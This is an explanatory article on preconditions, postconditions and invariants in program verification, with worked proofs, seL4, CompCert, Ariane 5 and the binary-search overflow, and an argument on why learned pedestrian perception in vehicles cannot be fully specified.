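# Preconditions, Postconditions and Invariants for Vehicle Software, and Their Limits for Learned Perception

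## What a specification is, and what a driving system computes

A specification defines which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, regardless of how a program computes them. For much safety-critical software, engineers can write one in mathematical notation and prove that the program meets it for every permitted input, including inputs they never tested. The method dates from the late 1960s and uses preconditions, postconditions and invariants.

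Self-driving vehicles and driver-assistance systems also depend on neural networks, which turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (laser ranging) into an estimate of what surrounds the vehicle, and in some designs directly into steering and braking commands. A training procedure fits these functions to examples, so no programmer writes them line by line. Whether the older method applies to them is easier to judge after seeing it used on a function small enough to check by hand.

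### A square root, specified

Take a function that receives an integer x and returns y, the whole-number part of √x. For x = 10 it should return 3.

The precondition is what must be true before the function runs for its guarantee to apply, here x ≥ 0. The postcondition is what the function guarantees when it finishes if the precondition held, here y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². The same inequalities appear in *Example from Elementary Number Theory*, a worked example for the proof system Nuprl. Neither condition specifies a method, so a programmer may count upwards from zero, use a table or do something cleverer.

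MIT's *Specifications* (2021), a course reading, describes the precondition as an obligation on the function's caller and the postcondition as an obligation on its implementer. If the caller passes −4, the function may return 0, crash or run forever without breaking the specification, because an "if … then" statement with a false first half is true whatever follows. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how well someone can tell whether the precondition holds, which is easy for an integer and much harder for a camera image.

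The usual notation for the whole arrangement is {P} C {Q}: if condition P holds before the program C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. Here that gives

{x ≥ 0} C {y² ≤ x < (y + 1)²}

Computer scientists call this a Hoare triple. Tony Hoare introduced it in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, with the braces around the program instead of the conditions. He noted that such conditions usually state general properties of the values and relations between them, and seldom particular values. This is why one line can cover every non-negative x. The clause "and C finishes" is a limitation, because proving that a program finishes takes a separate argument.

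One program that meets the specification counts upwards:

```
y := 0
while (y + 1)² ≤ x do
    y := y + 1
```

An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true at every step of a loop or running system. The invariant here is y² ≤ x. It holds at the start because y is 0 and the precondition guarantees 0 ≤ x. Each pass preserves it, since the program adds 1 to y only after checking that the new square will not exceed x. The loop stops when that check fails, which means x < (y + 1)². Combined with the invariant, this gives the postcondition, y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². For x = 10, y goes from 0 to 3 and stops there because 4² = 16 exceeds 10. Formal proof rules let a machine check this kind of reasoning.

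The value of y changes on every pass, but the condition on y remains true. The survey *Loop invariants* (2012) also distinguishes a quantity that stays unchanged from an "inductive" invariant, the kind used in proofs. Somewhat confusingly, writers on machine learning also call a function "invariant" if its output stays the same when someone shifts or darkens the input image. That property is better called invariance, and it has nothing to do with loops.

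### Complete and partial specifications

The postcondition above leaves exactly one acceptable y for each x. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call such a specification complete. A partial specification must admit at least one output for every legal input and may admit more. In both cases a function F meets the specification when

for every input I: pre(I) ⇒ post(I, F(I))

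If we drop half of the postcondition and keep only y² ≤ x, every correct square root program satisfies it, but so does a program that returns 0 for all inputs. The weaker condition is still useful because it rules out any answer whose square exceeds x, but proving that a program meets it does not prove that the program computes square roots.

It is also easy to write a specification that no program can meet. A teaching slide from the University of Washington contains a specification that requires a program to take a number x ≥ 0 and return the integer y such that y² = x. There are two such integers when x = 9, namely 3 and −3, but none when x = 2, so no program can return a correct result for that input.

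A specification can often allow several outputs without harm. A function that looks up a value in a list may return any position where the value occurs, if the caller does not care which. In perception, however, a cyclist is either there or not, and a partial specification allows wrong answers because nobody has managed to write the condition that would exclude them. For example, a detector that never draws a box satisfies the precise requirement that every box it draws lies inside the image.

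### The driving loop

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write a driving system as four functions that run one after another, over and over:

- sensing: o = g(s, e)
- perception: ŝ = h(o)
- control: u = π(ŝ)
- motion: the next state is f(s, u)

The state s holds the facts that matter for driving, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from the car in front. The surroundings e cover everything else that affects what the sensors record, such as low sun, rain, dirt on the lens or the colour of somebody's coat. The state and surroundings together produce an observation o, such as a camera image or a lidar scan. The perception component h turns o into an estimate ŝ (read "s-hat") of the state. The controller π uses ŝ to compute a command u, which moves the vehicle and so changes what the sensors record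 next. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. They judge the estimate ŝ against the actual state s, which is called the ground truth.

This notation is a simplification, since real systems often combine several images and f(s, u) has no obvious place for a pedestrian's decision to step off the kerb. A small calculation shows that the notation is still enough to locate the difficulty.

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 60 m ahead. For simplicity, its controller leaves no safety margin and brakes at the constant rate that would stop the car in exactly the estimated distance. Given the true distance, that rate is 3.3 m/s² and the car stops at the lorry's bumper. If perception overestimates every distance by 6 m, the controller brakes at 3.0 m/s² and the car hits the lorry at about 6 m/s. The controller still met its own specification, since it braked correctly for the distance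 it received. The fault lies in the perception function h, but specifying correct behaviour for h requires a postcondition that relates the estimate ŝ to the true state s, and h receives only the observation o.

The same problem arises with an invariant for the whole vehicle. A natural candidate is "the gap ahead exceeds the stopping distance". To be an invariant, this condition must still hold, for every e, after one full pass through the loop, when the state has become f(s, π(h(g(s, e)))). That expression includes the perception component, so any proof has to assume something about that component.

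A specification of h could follow *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception, which separates the task from the component. The task is a function T that gives the true answer for each input, such as the correct set of bounding boxes for each camera image. The component, here h, is another function with the same kinds of input and output, which its developers intend to approximate T. A proof about h would need a formula for T, which this definition does not supply.

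### Functions fitted to examples

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights), adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with three such units that computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

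max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

For the inputs 3 and 5, the units yield 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. Bollig then gives a second network of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and remarks that it is less clear what this one computes. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), which looks like an approximation of the larger number. But for −3 and −5 it returns about 2.07, when the larger number is −3. We can tell that this would be an error for a maximum function because "the larger of two numbers" specifies the correct output for every pair.

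Perception networks have the same parts on a far larger scale, with pixels as inputs and often millions of weights. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. They collect labelled examples, which are images paired with the desired answers, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the labels.

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit specification of what perception should detect, though not a mathematically precise one. Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data cannot replace a specification, because a training set is finite and may not be representative of what the vehicle will meet, whereas a specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases. They also argue that training is not verification, because it fits the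 network to those same examples. The three published outputs of Bollig's second network illustrate the limits of finite examples. They are close to the larger number but do not establish what the network does with negative inputs.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

The four-function loop describes a modular design, in which a perception component passes ŝ to a separate control component. An end-to-end design replaces h and π with one network that maps the observation o directly to the command u.

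A modular design gives engineers more to write conditions about than an end-to-end network does. In a modular design, ŝ contains quantities with agreed meanings, such as a distance in metres, so an engineer can at least try to bound the difference between ŝ and s. The controller may be an ordinary program with a complete specification of its own. An end-to-end network need not produce any such estimate, and its intermediate values have no agreed meaning that a postcondition could refer to. An engineer can still set requirements on the command or the resulting motion, but whether a command is right depends on the true state of the road, and the engineer may have no intermediate estimate to check against that state.

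### Two meanings of "deterministic"

"Deterministic" has different meanings for programs and specifications. A program is deterministic if it always returns the same output for the same input, while a specification is deterministic if it allows only one output for each input, which is what "complete" meant above. To keep the two meanings apart, MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026) calls a specification that allows several outputs "underdetermined", and explains that a deterministic program can satisfy one. For example, a program that always returns −3 satisfies a specification that requires any y with y² = 9. The common explanation that the trouble arises because neural networks are random or unpredictable confuses these two meanings.

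A trained network with fixed weights is normally deterministic, or very nearly so, unless its designers add random sampling. It performs the same multiplications and additions each time, but rounding can cause small differences. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in their last digits, and different chips and software libraries may add in different orders. Repeated runs on a single graphics processor typically agree, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

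Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured the effect on Raspberry Pi boards, which are small hobby computers and not vehicle hardware. They ran one image classifier on 1,000 images through two software backends on the same chip. The output numbers differed for every image, agreeing on average in about 15 of 23 binary digits, but the predicted labels were all the same. When they converted the network to 8-bit integers, the outputs matched exactly. The paper also cites earlier work in which researchers crafted images that received different labels on different processors, so the effect is not always negligible. On ordinary images, though, it looks like a minor problem that engineering can remove.

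The classifier's accuracy in that experiment, 63.4% on its test set, is more telling. Both backends produced the same labels on the 1,000 images compared, including the wrong ones, so perfect repeatability would not have corrected any errors.

Peper and colleagues treat g, h, π and f as deterministic, so all the randomness in the driving loop comes from outside, through e. The same junction with the same traffic produces one image at noon and another in drizzle at dusk, and h may be right about the first but wrong about the second. Because h is deterministic, it will repeat that error if exactly the same image recurs.

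It is harder to state what "right" means for every image. For an image classifier, Bollig observes, one would have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) presents this as an advantage of deep learning algorithms, which suit problems that nobody can specify in detail because they do not require an explicit specification. On either view, the lack of a specification is a large part of why engineers chose a network, not an oversight that more diligence would have avoided. If nobody can write the postcondition that defines when h is correct, engineers need to know how much of what {P} C {Q} guarantees for ordinary programs a vehicle can still have, and what they can prove or check in place of the rest.

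## How ordinary programs are specified and proved correct

To prove a triple {P} C {Q}, one goes through the program's text statement by statement, without running it, and shows that if a certain condition holds before each statement, another holds after it. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to Alan Turing's 1949 paper *Checking a large routine*, and Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, gave it a general form. Floyd drew programs as flowcharts and attached a proposition to every arrow. He then checked separately for each box that if the proposition on the incoming arrow is true, the one on the outgoing arrow must be true as well. If every box passes and the first proposition is true when the program starts, then if the program exits, the proposition at that exit is true, however many steps the program took.

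Floyd also saw that a programmer need not write all the propositions. If the programmer supplied one at each entrance and one inside each innermost loop, a machine could work out the others and attempt the proof. Current verification tools divide the work in much the same way. The proposition inside the loop, called the invariant, usually takes the most thought to write.

### Hoare's rules

Hoare applied Floyd's method to program text instead of flowcharts. His rules for a small language of assignments and loops, in the notation used here, are:

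- Assignment: {Q with E in place of x} x := E {Q}
- Sequence: from {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, conclude {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}
- Consequence: from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P′} C {Q′}, provided P′ implies P and Q implies Q′
- Loop: from {I and B} C {I}, conclude {I} while B do C {I and not B}

The assignment rule works backwards, from the condition that must hold after an assignment to the one that must hold before it. Suppose x ≤ 10 must hold after x := x + 1. Replacing x by x + 1 in that condition gives x + 1 ≤ 10, so x ≤ 9 must hold beforehand. Floyd's rule works forwards and gives the strongest condition that holds after the assignment, but that condition has to mention the value the program has overwritten. If x ≤ 9 holds before the same assignment, the condition afterwards is that there was some old value x₀ such that x₀ ≤ 9 and x = x₀ + 1.

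The consequence rule lets a caller supply more than a program needs, or use less than it guarantees. In the loop rule, I is the invariant. If one pass of the loop body preserves I whenever the test B is true, then any number of passes preserves it, and B is false when the loop stops.

### Weakest preconditions

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, turned this backward reasoning into a calculation. He wrote wp(C, Q) for the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees C will finish and leave Q true. For the assignment above,

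wp(x := x + 1, x ≤ 10) = (x ≤ 9)

The condition x = 4 would also be sufficient, but it excludes other starting values that work. For two consecutive statements, the calculation starts with the last one: wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q)). C meets its specification if P implies wp(C, Q). Once wp(C, Q) has been calculated, this implication is a statement of ordinary logic that contains no program code.

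Dijkstra used the same calculation to find programs. To set m to the larger of x and y, he wrote the postcondition "(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y" and tried the assignment m := x. Its weakest precondition simplifies to x ≥ y, so the program should use that assignment only when x ≥ y. Similarly, m := y requires y ≥ x, and the two cases cover every input.

The calculation needs a program text and a postcondition. A trained network's arithmetic can serve as the program text, but perception lacks a postcondition.

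### A complete proof

Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r:

```
r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

All the variables are integers. The precondition is x ≥ 0 and y > 0, and the postcondition is x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r < y. For the invariant, take the postcondition without its last part:

I: x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0

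We first have to show that I holds when the loop begins. We work backwards through the two opening assignments, replacing q with 0 and then r with x. This turns I into x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0. The equation is always true, and the precondition guarantees x ≥ 0.

Next, one pass must preserve I. Replacing q by q + 1 gives x = (q + 1)·y + r and r ≥ 0. Replacing r by r − y then gives

x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0

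which simplifies to x = q·y + r and r ≥ y. The first half is already in I, and the second is the loop test, which was true or the pass would not have started.

When the loop stops, its test is false, so r < y. Together with I, that is the postcondition. For x = 17 and y = 5 the values are:

| Passes completed | q | r | 5q + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
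| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

The program stops there because 2 is less than 5. The table shows one division, whereas the proof covers every permitted x and y.

The invariant fails briefly inside each pass. After the first subtraction, r is 12 while q is still 0, so 5q + r is 12 until the next assignment restores the invariant. This is harmless because nothing else reads q and r in between. A lapse halfway through a cycle would matter for a moving vehicle, which can hit something at any moment.

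### Proving that the program stops

That proof did not use y > 0. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero from r forever, but the triple is still true because it describes only what holds if the program finishes. Hoare's version allowed this case because its only precondition was that the variables were non-negative integers. He stated that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program ends.

Computer scientists call this weaker result partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program finish. The division program finishes because each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and the invariant keeps r from going below 0. Starting from 17, r can fall at most 17 times. A shrinking quantity like r is called a variant.

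Floyd's general method for proving that a program ends uses any set of values that contains no endless descending sequence. Whole numbers from zero upwards qualify, but positive fractions do not, since 1, ½, ¼ and so on shrink for ever. Floyd used a pair of numbers to prove that his own division program ended. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre redoes the proof with Why3, a modern verification tool, and considers the use of a pair needlessly complicated.

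Dijkstra's weakest precondition must guarantee termination, so it excludes y = 0. For this program and postcondition, it is exactly x ≥ 0 and y > 0.

The specification is still incomplete. A program that sets x, q and r all to 0 satisfies the postcondition without doing the division, because 0 = 0·y + 0 and 0 < y. The postcondition should also have required x and y to keep their original values. Dijkstra covers this requirement in his examples by writing "for fixed x and y". The proof rules would not have detected the omission, so a person has to notice it.

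### Contracts and blame

Large programs consist of many routines, often written by different people, that call one another. Meyer, in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), treats each routine's precondition and postcondition as a contract between the caller and the routine. He compares it to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel weighs 8 kg, the courier has no obligation to deliver it.

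The contract also determines which code is at fault. A call that breaks the precondition is a bug in the caller, while a broken postcondition after a valid call is a bug in the routine. If a caller passes y = 0 to the division program and it hangs, the bug is in the caller.

Meyer argued that each condition should be the responsibility of either the caller or the routine, but not both, a rule many programmers still resist. The usual advice was defensive programming, in which every routine checks its inputs even if the caller has already checked them. Meyer objected that redundant checks add code, and more code means more places for errors. Under his rule, the caller must guarantee the precondition but need not test it, for example when an earlier step's postcondition already implies it.

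For the braking controller described earlier, a contract might require the estimated distance to be within one metre of the true distance. Under Meyer's rule, the 6 m overestimate would then be a fault in the perception system. This is correct but of little use while the car is moving, because the perception system cannot test its estimate the way a caller of the division program can compare y with zero.

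### Proofs of real software

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that a small general-purpose kernel follows its specification. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof covers 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that produced it. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand, and a program checked every step.

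The team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does and a more detailed one that includes the data structures. They then proved that the C code follows the detailed specification and that the detailed specification follows the abstract one. Any Hoare triple that holds for the abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code. They also proved that every call to the kernel finishes.

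Most of the effort went into the more than 150 invariants. A simple one requires every backward link in a linked list to point to the right element. Any kernel code that changes memory could break such an invariant, so the team had to prove that none does.

The proof took about 20 person-years, including 11 specific to seL4, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take 6 person-years next time. Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that student projects and work on another processor had exposed before verification began in earnest.

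The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the management of processor caches were all correct. Some of these assumptions have since been removed. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports a further proof, for two processor families, that the executable code matches the C code, so the compiler need not be trusted on those processors.

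According to slides from the Chinese carmaker NIO, its ONVO L60 entered mass production in September 2024 with an operating system based on the seL4 kernel. The seL4 project warns that some properties are proved only for certain platforms and configurations, so knowing that a car uses seL4 is not enough to tell which guarantees apply to it. Proofs about the kernel also do not cover what a perception program running on it computes.

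A faulty compiler can turn a proved program into a wrong executable. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* presents CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, which translates a large subset of C into machine instructions for a processor popular in avionics. Its specification requires the compiled program to behave as the source program does, provided the source does nothing undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 76% were the proof. On a small set of test programs, the code CompCert produced ran 12% slower on average than code from GCC, a widely used compiler, at GCC's second optimisation level.

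Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the same specification, because it would never produce wrong code. It would be correct but useless, like the detector that never draws a box.

CompCert's register allocator was hard to prove correct directly. It must assign a program's many temporary values to a few hardware registers, and two values needed at the same time must not share one. Leroy used an unproved search procedure to find an assignment and a simple, proved checker to accept or reject it. The compiler aborts if the check fails. This works because a short program can decide whether an assignment is valid without using any information about how the search found it. A similar checker for a pedestrian detector would itself have to determine where the pedestrians are.

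Leroy also lists what a user of CompCert must still trust: the parser, the assembler and linker, the tools that produced the compiler, the proof assistant, and the formal definitions of the two languages. He calls the definitions perhaps the most delicate of these, because no proof can show that a formal definition of C agrees with what programmers mean by C.

Proofs about transport software more often cover narrower properties. SPARK is a restricted version of the Ada programming language with tools that check contracts written in the code. *Are We There Yet?* (Chapman and Schanda, 2014) describes its use for iFACTS, a system that helps British air traffic controllers predict conflicts between aircraft. The tools generated roughly 150,000 logical statements and proved almost 99% of them automatically. The proofs were mainly meant to show that the program had no run-time errors, such as overflow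 and division by zero. This is a partial specification, since a program without such errors can still predict the wrong flight path. Airbus similarly used Caveat, a forerunner of the Frama-C tools for C programs, and *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris et al., 2009) reports that its proofs replaced some unit tests.

### Binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. Two variables, low and high, mark the ends of the remaining stretch, and the usual way to find its middle is

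mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down

Joshua Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra – Read All About It* (2006) that this line was wrong in the code he had written for Java's standard library. He had followed a version from Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* that Bentley had proved correct. The library's version ran for about nine years before someone reported the failure.

The mistake appears only in very long lists. A standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, their sum comes out as −1,794,967,296, and mid becomes about −897 million. The program then looks for a list element at a negative position and crashes.

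Weakest preconditions locate the gap exactly. The search needs low ≤ mid ≤ high. For mathematical integers, the weakest precondition of the line is low ≤ high, which the search guarantees. For Java's integers, with low at least 0, it is

low ≤ high and low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647

Bentley's proof was about mathematical integers. Replacing the line with mid := low + (high − low) / 2 removes the extra condition.

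Hoare had already dealt with overflow in 1969, when he described three things a machine might do if a sum is too large: stop, return the largest number it can hold, or wrap round. His basic axioms for non-negative numbers hold in all three cases. He later recalled wanting axioms weak enough to suit the very different computers of the time (Hoare, 2009, *Retrospective*). He wrote in 1969 that a proof that depends on a particular treatment of overflow must list it among the program's preconditions. The method could therefore express the missing condition, but nobody had written it down.

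### Ariane 5

The same kind of omission destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. That July, the inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement.

The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed within that range. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed faster, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

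The engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected. They had identified seven conversions that could overflow, but protected only four to limit the load on the processor. They judged that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the other three values in range, and for Ariane 4 they were right. But the code contained no record of this reasoning, and the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

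Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argued in *Put It in the Contract* that a written precondition on the conversion would have prevented the loss. Eiffel Software, Meyer's company, recommends the article as "a sobering reminder" of what happens without contracts. Their argument has merit, because a visible limit would have given reviewers something to compare with the new trajectory, but somebody would still have had to make the comparison. The accident also shows a weakness in Meyer's advice against redundant checks. Omitting a check is safe while the software's surroundings guarantee the condition, but those surroundings changed when the software moved to another rocket.

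### The model and the world

Both failures involved a condition that someone could have written in one line. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) raised a problem that writing conditions more carefully would not solve. It opens with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning radar in Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen.

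Smith argued that a computer acts on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. A program proof compares the program with a specification, which is also written in terms of a model. The proof does not compare the model with the world, and Smith held that nobody had an adequate theory of how the two relate. He suggested calling the result "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". The Thule software could have met a specification that did not provide for the moon and still reported the moon as missiles.

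James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, made a different argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as text from a program as a cause of events in a machine. Mathematics can establish facts about the text, but no proof can guarantee what a particular machine will do. That is an empirical question, because chips overheat and circuits fail. Fetzer was arguing partly against Hoare's opening claim that "computer programming is an exact science", in which all the consequences of running a program follow in principle from its text.

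The article started an angry dispute. Ten computer scientists, among them David Gries and Nancy Leveson, wrote to the journal in 1989 that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, and that nobody in it promised certainty about physical machines. Dobson and Randell (1989), in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*, were more sympathetic to Fetzer. They thought specialists might know the limits of a proof, but the field's public image suggested a stronger guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that the same difficulty arises in all applied mathematics, where a theorem is about a model and someone has to judge how well the model fits reality.

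Hoare's 1969 paper supports both sides. Besides the sentence Fetzer attacked, it states that a proof holds only if the machine conforms to the axioms, and that confidence in the results is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Fetzer was right that this leaves an empirical assumption, but he overstated its importance. The seL4 proof helped remove 144 defects from the C code. Its stated assumptions include a correct compiler and correct hardware. Other people can examine them, and later work removed the compiler assumption on two processor families.

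Smith's argument is the more serious one for a vehicle. Engineers design a processor to match a written description of its instructions, so the model used in a proof can be checked against that description. Trustworthy Systems concedes that even a contract for ordinary software may state something its authors did not mean, or rest on assumptions that do not apply. But the terms in such a contract, such as memory addresses and list elements, have exact definitions inside the computer, while "pedestrian" has none, and no manual describes every arrangement of pixels that a pedestrian can produce.

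## Why "every pedestrian is detected" is hard to write as a postcondition

In the triple {P} C {Q}, a trained pedestrian detector can take the place of C, and P can simply be "true", which permits any image. The difficulty is Q. "The detector finds every pedestrian in the image" sounds as definite as the postcondition for a square root, but nobody has turned it into a formula that a proof could use. The argument that nobody can do so runs as follows:

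1. A proof can establish a postcondition only if its terms have formal definitions.
2. The world and people's use of language settle what counts as a pedestrian or a lane. Pixel values do not.
3. Nobody knows an adequate definition of these terms as a condition on pixels.
4. Therefore nobody can write a complete specification of a component that finds pedestrians or lanes in images.

Proof tools need formally defined requirements. Khlaaf and Ryan explain in *Verification of the learned model* that tools such as Reluplex, an early verifier for neural networks, take requirements as mathematical constraints, and that the specifications of perception systems are not well suited to this form.

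Some networks have inputs with exact meanings. *CAMUS*, by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, describes a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft that receives the position of an intruding aircraft as numbers. Researchers could therefore write its safety requirements as inequalities and prove them. A camera image is also a list of numbers, but none of them means "intruder" or "pedestrian". People decide what such words cover, and the things they describe change. On German roads, for example, temporary yellow lines override white ones that are still visible beside them. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* gives face masks and e-scooters as examples of changes that a perception component has to keep up with.

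The claim that nobody knows a pixel-level definition of a pedestrian describes only present knowledge, and writers differ in how strongly they doubt that perception can be specified. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. They conclude that perception "may not be completely specifiable". Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, call a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception "very hard, if not impossible".

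The cautious wording is right because the premises do not rule out such a specification. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers from 0 to 255, so there are about 10 to the power 7,224,720 possible images, which is a finite number. A table with the right answer for each image would be a complete specification in the mathematical sense, if people could agree on the answers, but nobody could write, store or check it.

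Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the software methods that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, recommends. They estimated that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods still apply, even if people can read and understand the implementation.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A partial definition is much easier to write. Salay and Czarnecki take a classifier F that receives a camera image I and answers yes if it shows a pedestrian and no otherwise. Any image is a legal input, so the requirement pre(I) ⇒ post(I, F(I)) reduces to its second half. That half can contain two types of condition:

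- sufficient: if I satisfies C, then F(I) = yes
- necessary: if F(I) = yes, then I satisfies D

Their sufficient condition is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, and is standing. Their necessary condition is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall. F may answer either way for any object under 8 feet that does not meet the sufficient condition. A complete specification would need one condition that is both sufficient and necessary.

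Salay and Czarnecki suggest using even the loose upper limit as a fallback. If a trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the vehicle treats the object as a pedestrian provided it is under 8 feet tall. But the two conditions still leave much undecided, as a few ordinary street scenes show.

| Object | Standing body with all its parts? | Under 8 feet? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
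| Adult standing at the kerb | yes | yes | yes |
| Wheelchair user | no | yes | yes |
| Mannequin in a shop window | yes | yes | no |
| Life-size poster of a person | yes, as far as the image shows | yes | no |
| Person pushing a bicycle | not if the frame hides a leg | yes | yes |

A classifier that misses every wheelchair user satisfies both conditions, so proving that a classifier meets them would not protect wheelchair users. The mannequin satisfies the sufficient condition, so a classifier that correctly labelled it as not a pedestrian would fail verification. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that their conditions hold only "with high likelihood", but a formal proof treats a condition as exact.

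Someone has to decide whether a person with a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist or two separate objects. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, the vehicle did not correctly identify an imminent collision with the bicycle until just before impact. The same white paper leaves open when a list of relevant objects (cars, bikes, pedestrians, wheelchairs and so on) is sufficiently complete.

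Adding conditions can fix individual cases. Salay and Czarnecki propose using context, for example that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. This condition excludes the mannequin, but it also excludes a person dressing the window, which is a harmless mistake for a car to make. It also introduces "shop window", another term without a definition in pixels.

### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. In formal logic, their sufficient condition looks roughly like this:

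I contains parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h such that Leg(l), Leg(l′), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a′), Head(h), the parts are connected, l ≠ l′ and a ≠ a′

Some parts of the formula are exact, such as l ≠ l′, which prevents one leg from counting twice. But to check the formula against an image, a program must decide whether a group of pixels is a leg, and "leg" is as undefined as "pedestrian". Defining a leg as a connected thigh, knee, calf and foot would only replace one undefined term with four. The square root postcondition needs no further definitions, because y² ≤ x contains only arithmetic.

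The height limit is also hard to check from an image, which records height in pixels rather than feet. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance Z appears f·H/Z pixels tall, where f is a constant of the camera. If f is 1,000, a person 1.8 m tall appears 90 pixels tall at 20 m. A 3.6 m figure on a billboard 40 m away also appears 90 pixels tall, although it is well over 8 feet. Lidar could measure the distance, but then a program has to decide which lidar points belong to the figure.

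Salay and Czarnecki propose a specification language closer to images, such as a wire-frame model of the body that a program can fit to pixels. They mention the Deformable Part Model, a detection method that represents a body as a set of movable parts. Developers still train this model partly from examples, so a proof that a detector meets it would show that one fitted model agrees with another. Salay and Czarnecki accept it as a specification because a person can inspect it to see which shapes it covers. This helps a reviewer, but the model can still be wrong about what a pedestrian looks like.

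### Two scenes with the same image

Even with a perfect definition of "pedestrian", a detector could not always satisfy the postcondition, because scenes with and without a pedestrian can produce the same image. Suppose a van is parked at the kerb, with a child behind it in one scene and nobody behind it in another. If no part of the child, no shadow and no reflection reaches the camera, both scenes produce the same image o. The postcondition "the output is yes exactly when a child is within 20 m of the car" requires h(o) = yes in the first scene and h(o) = no in the second. Since h is a function, it returns only one answer for o, and that answer is wrong in one of the scenes.

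In the notation of the driving loop, the argument needs two states and surroundings with

g(s₁, e₁) = g(s₂, e₂)

for which the required answers differ. No h can then be right in both, however much data its developers collect. The specification is impossible to meet, like the one that asked for an integer whose square is 2. A sufficiently good poster causes the same trouble as the van, because its image may match that of a real person.

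Extra sensors and memory reduce the number of such pairs. If the child walked behind the van in full view of the camera, the car can use earlier images to tell the two scenes apart. Earlier images do not help if the child was already behind the van when the car turned into the street.

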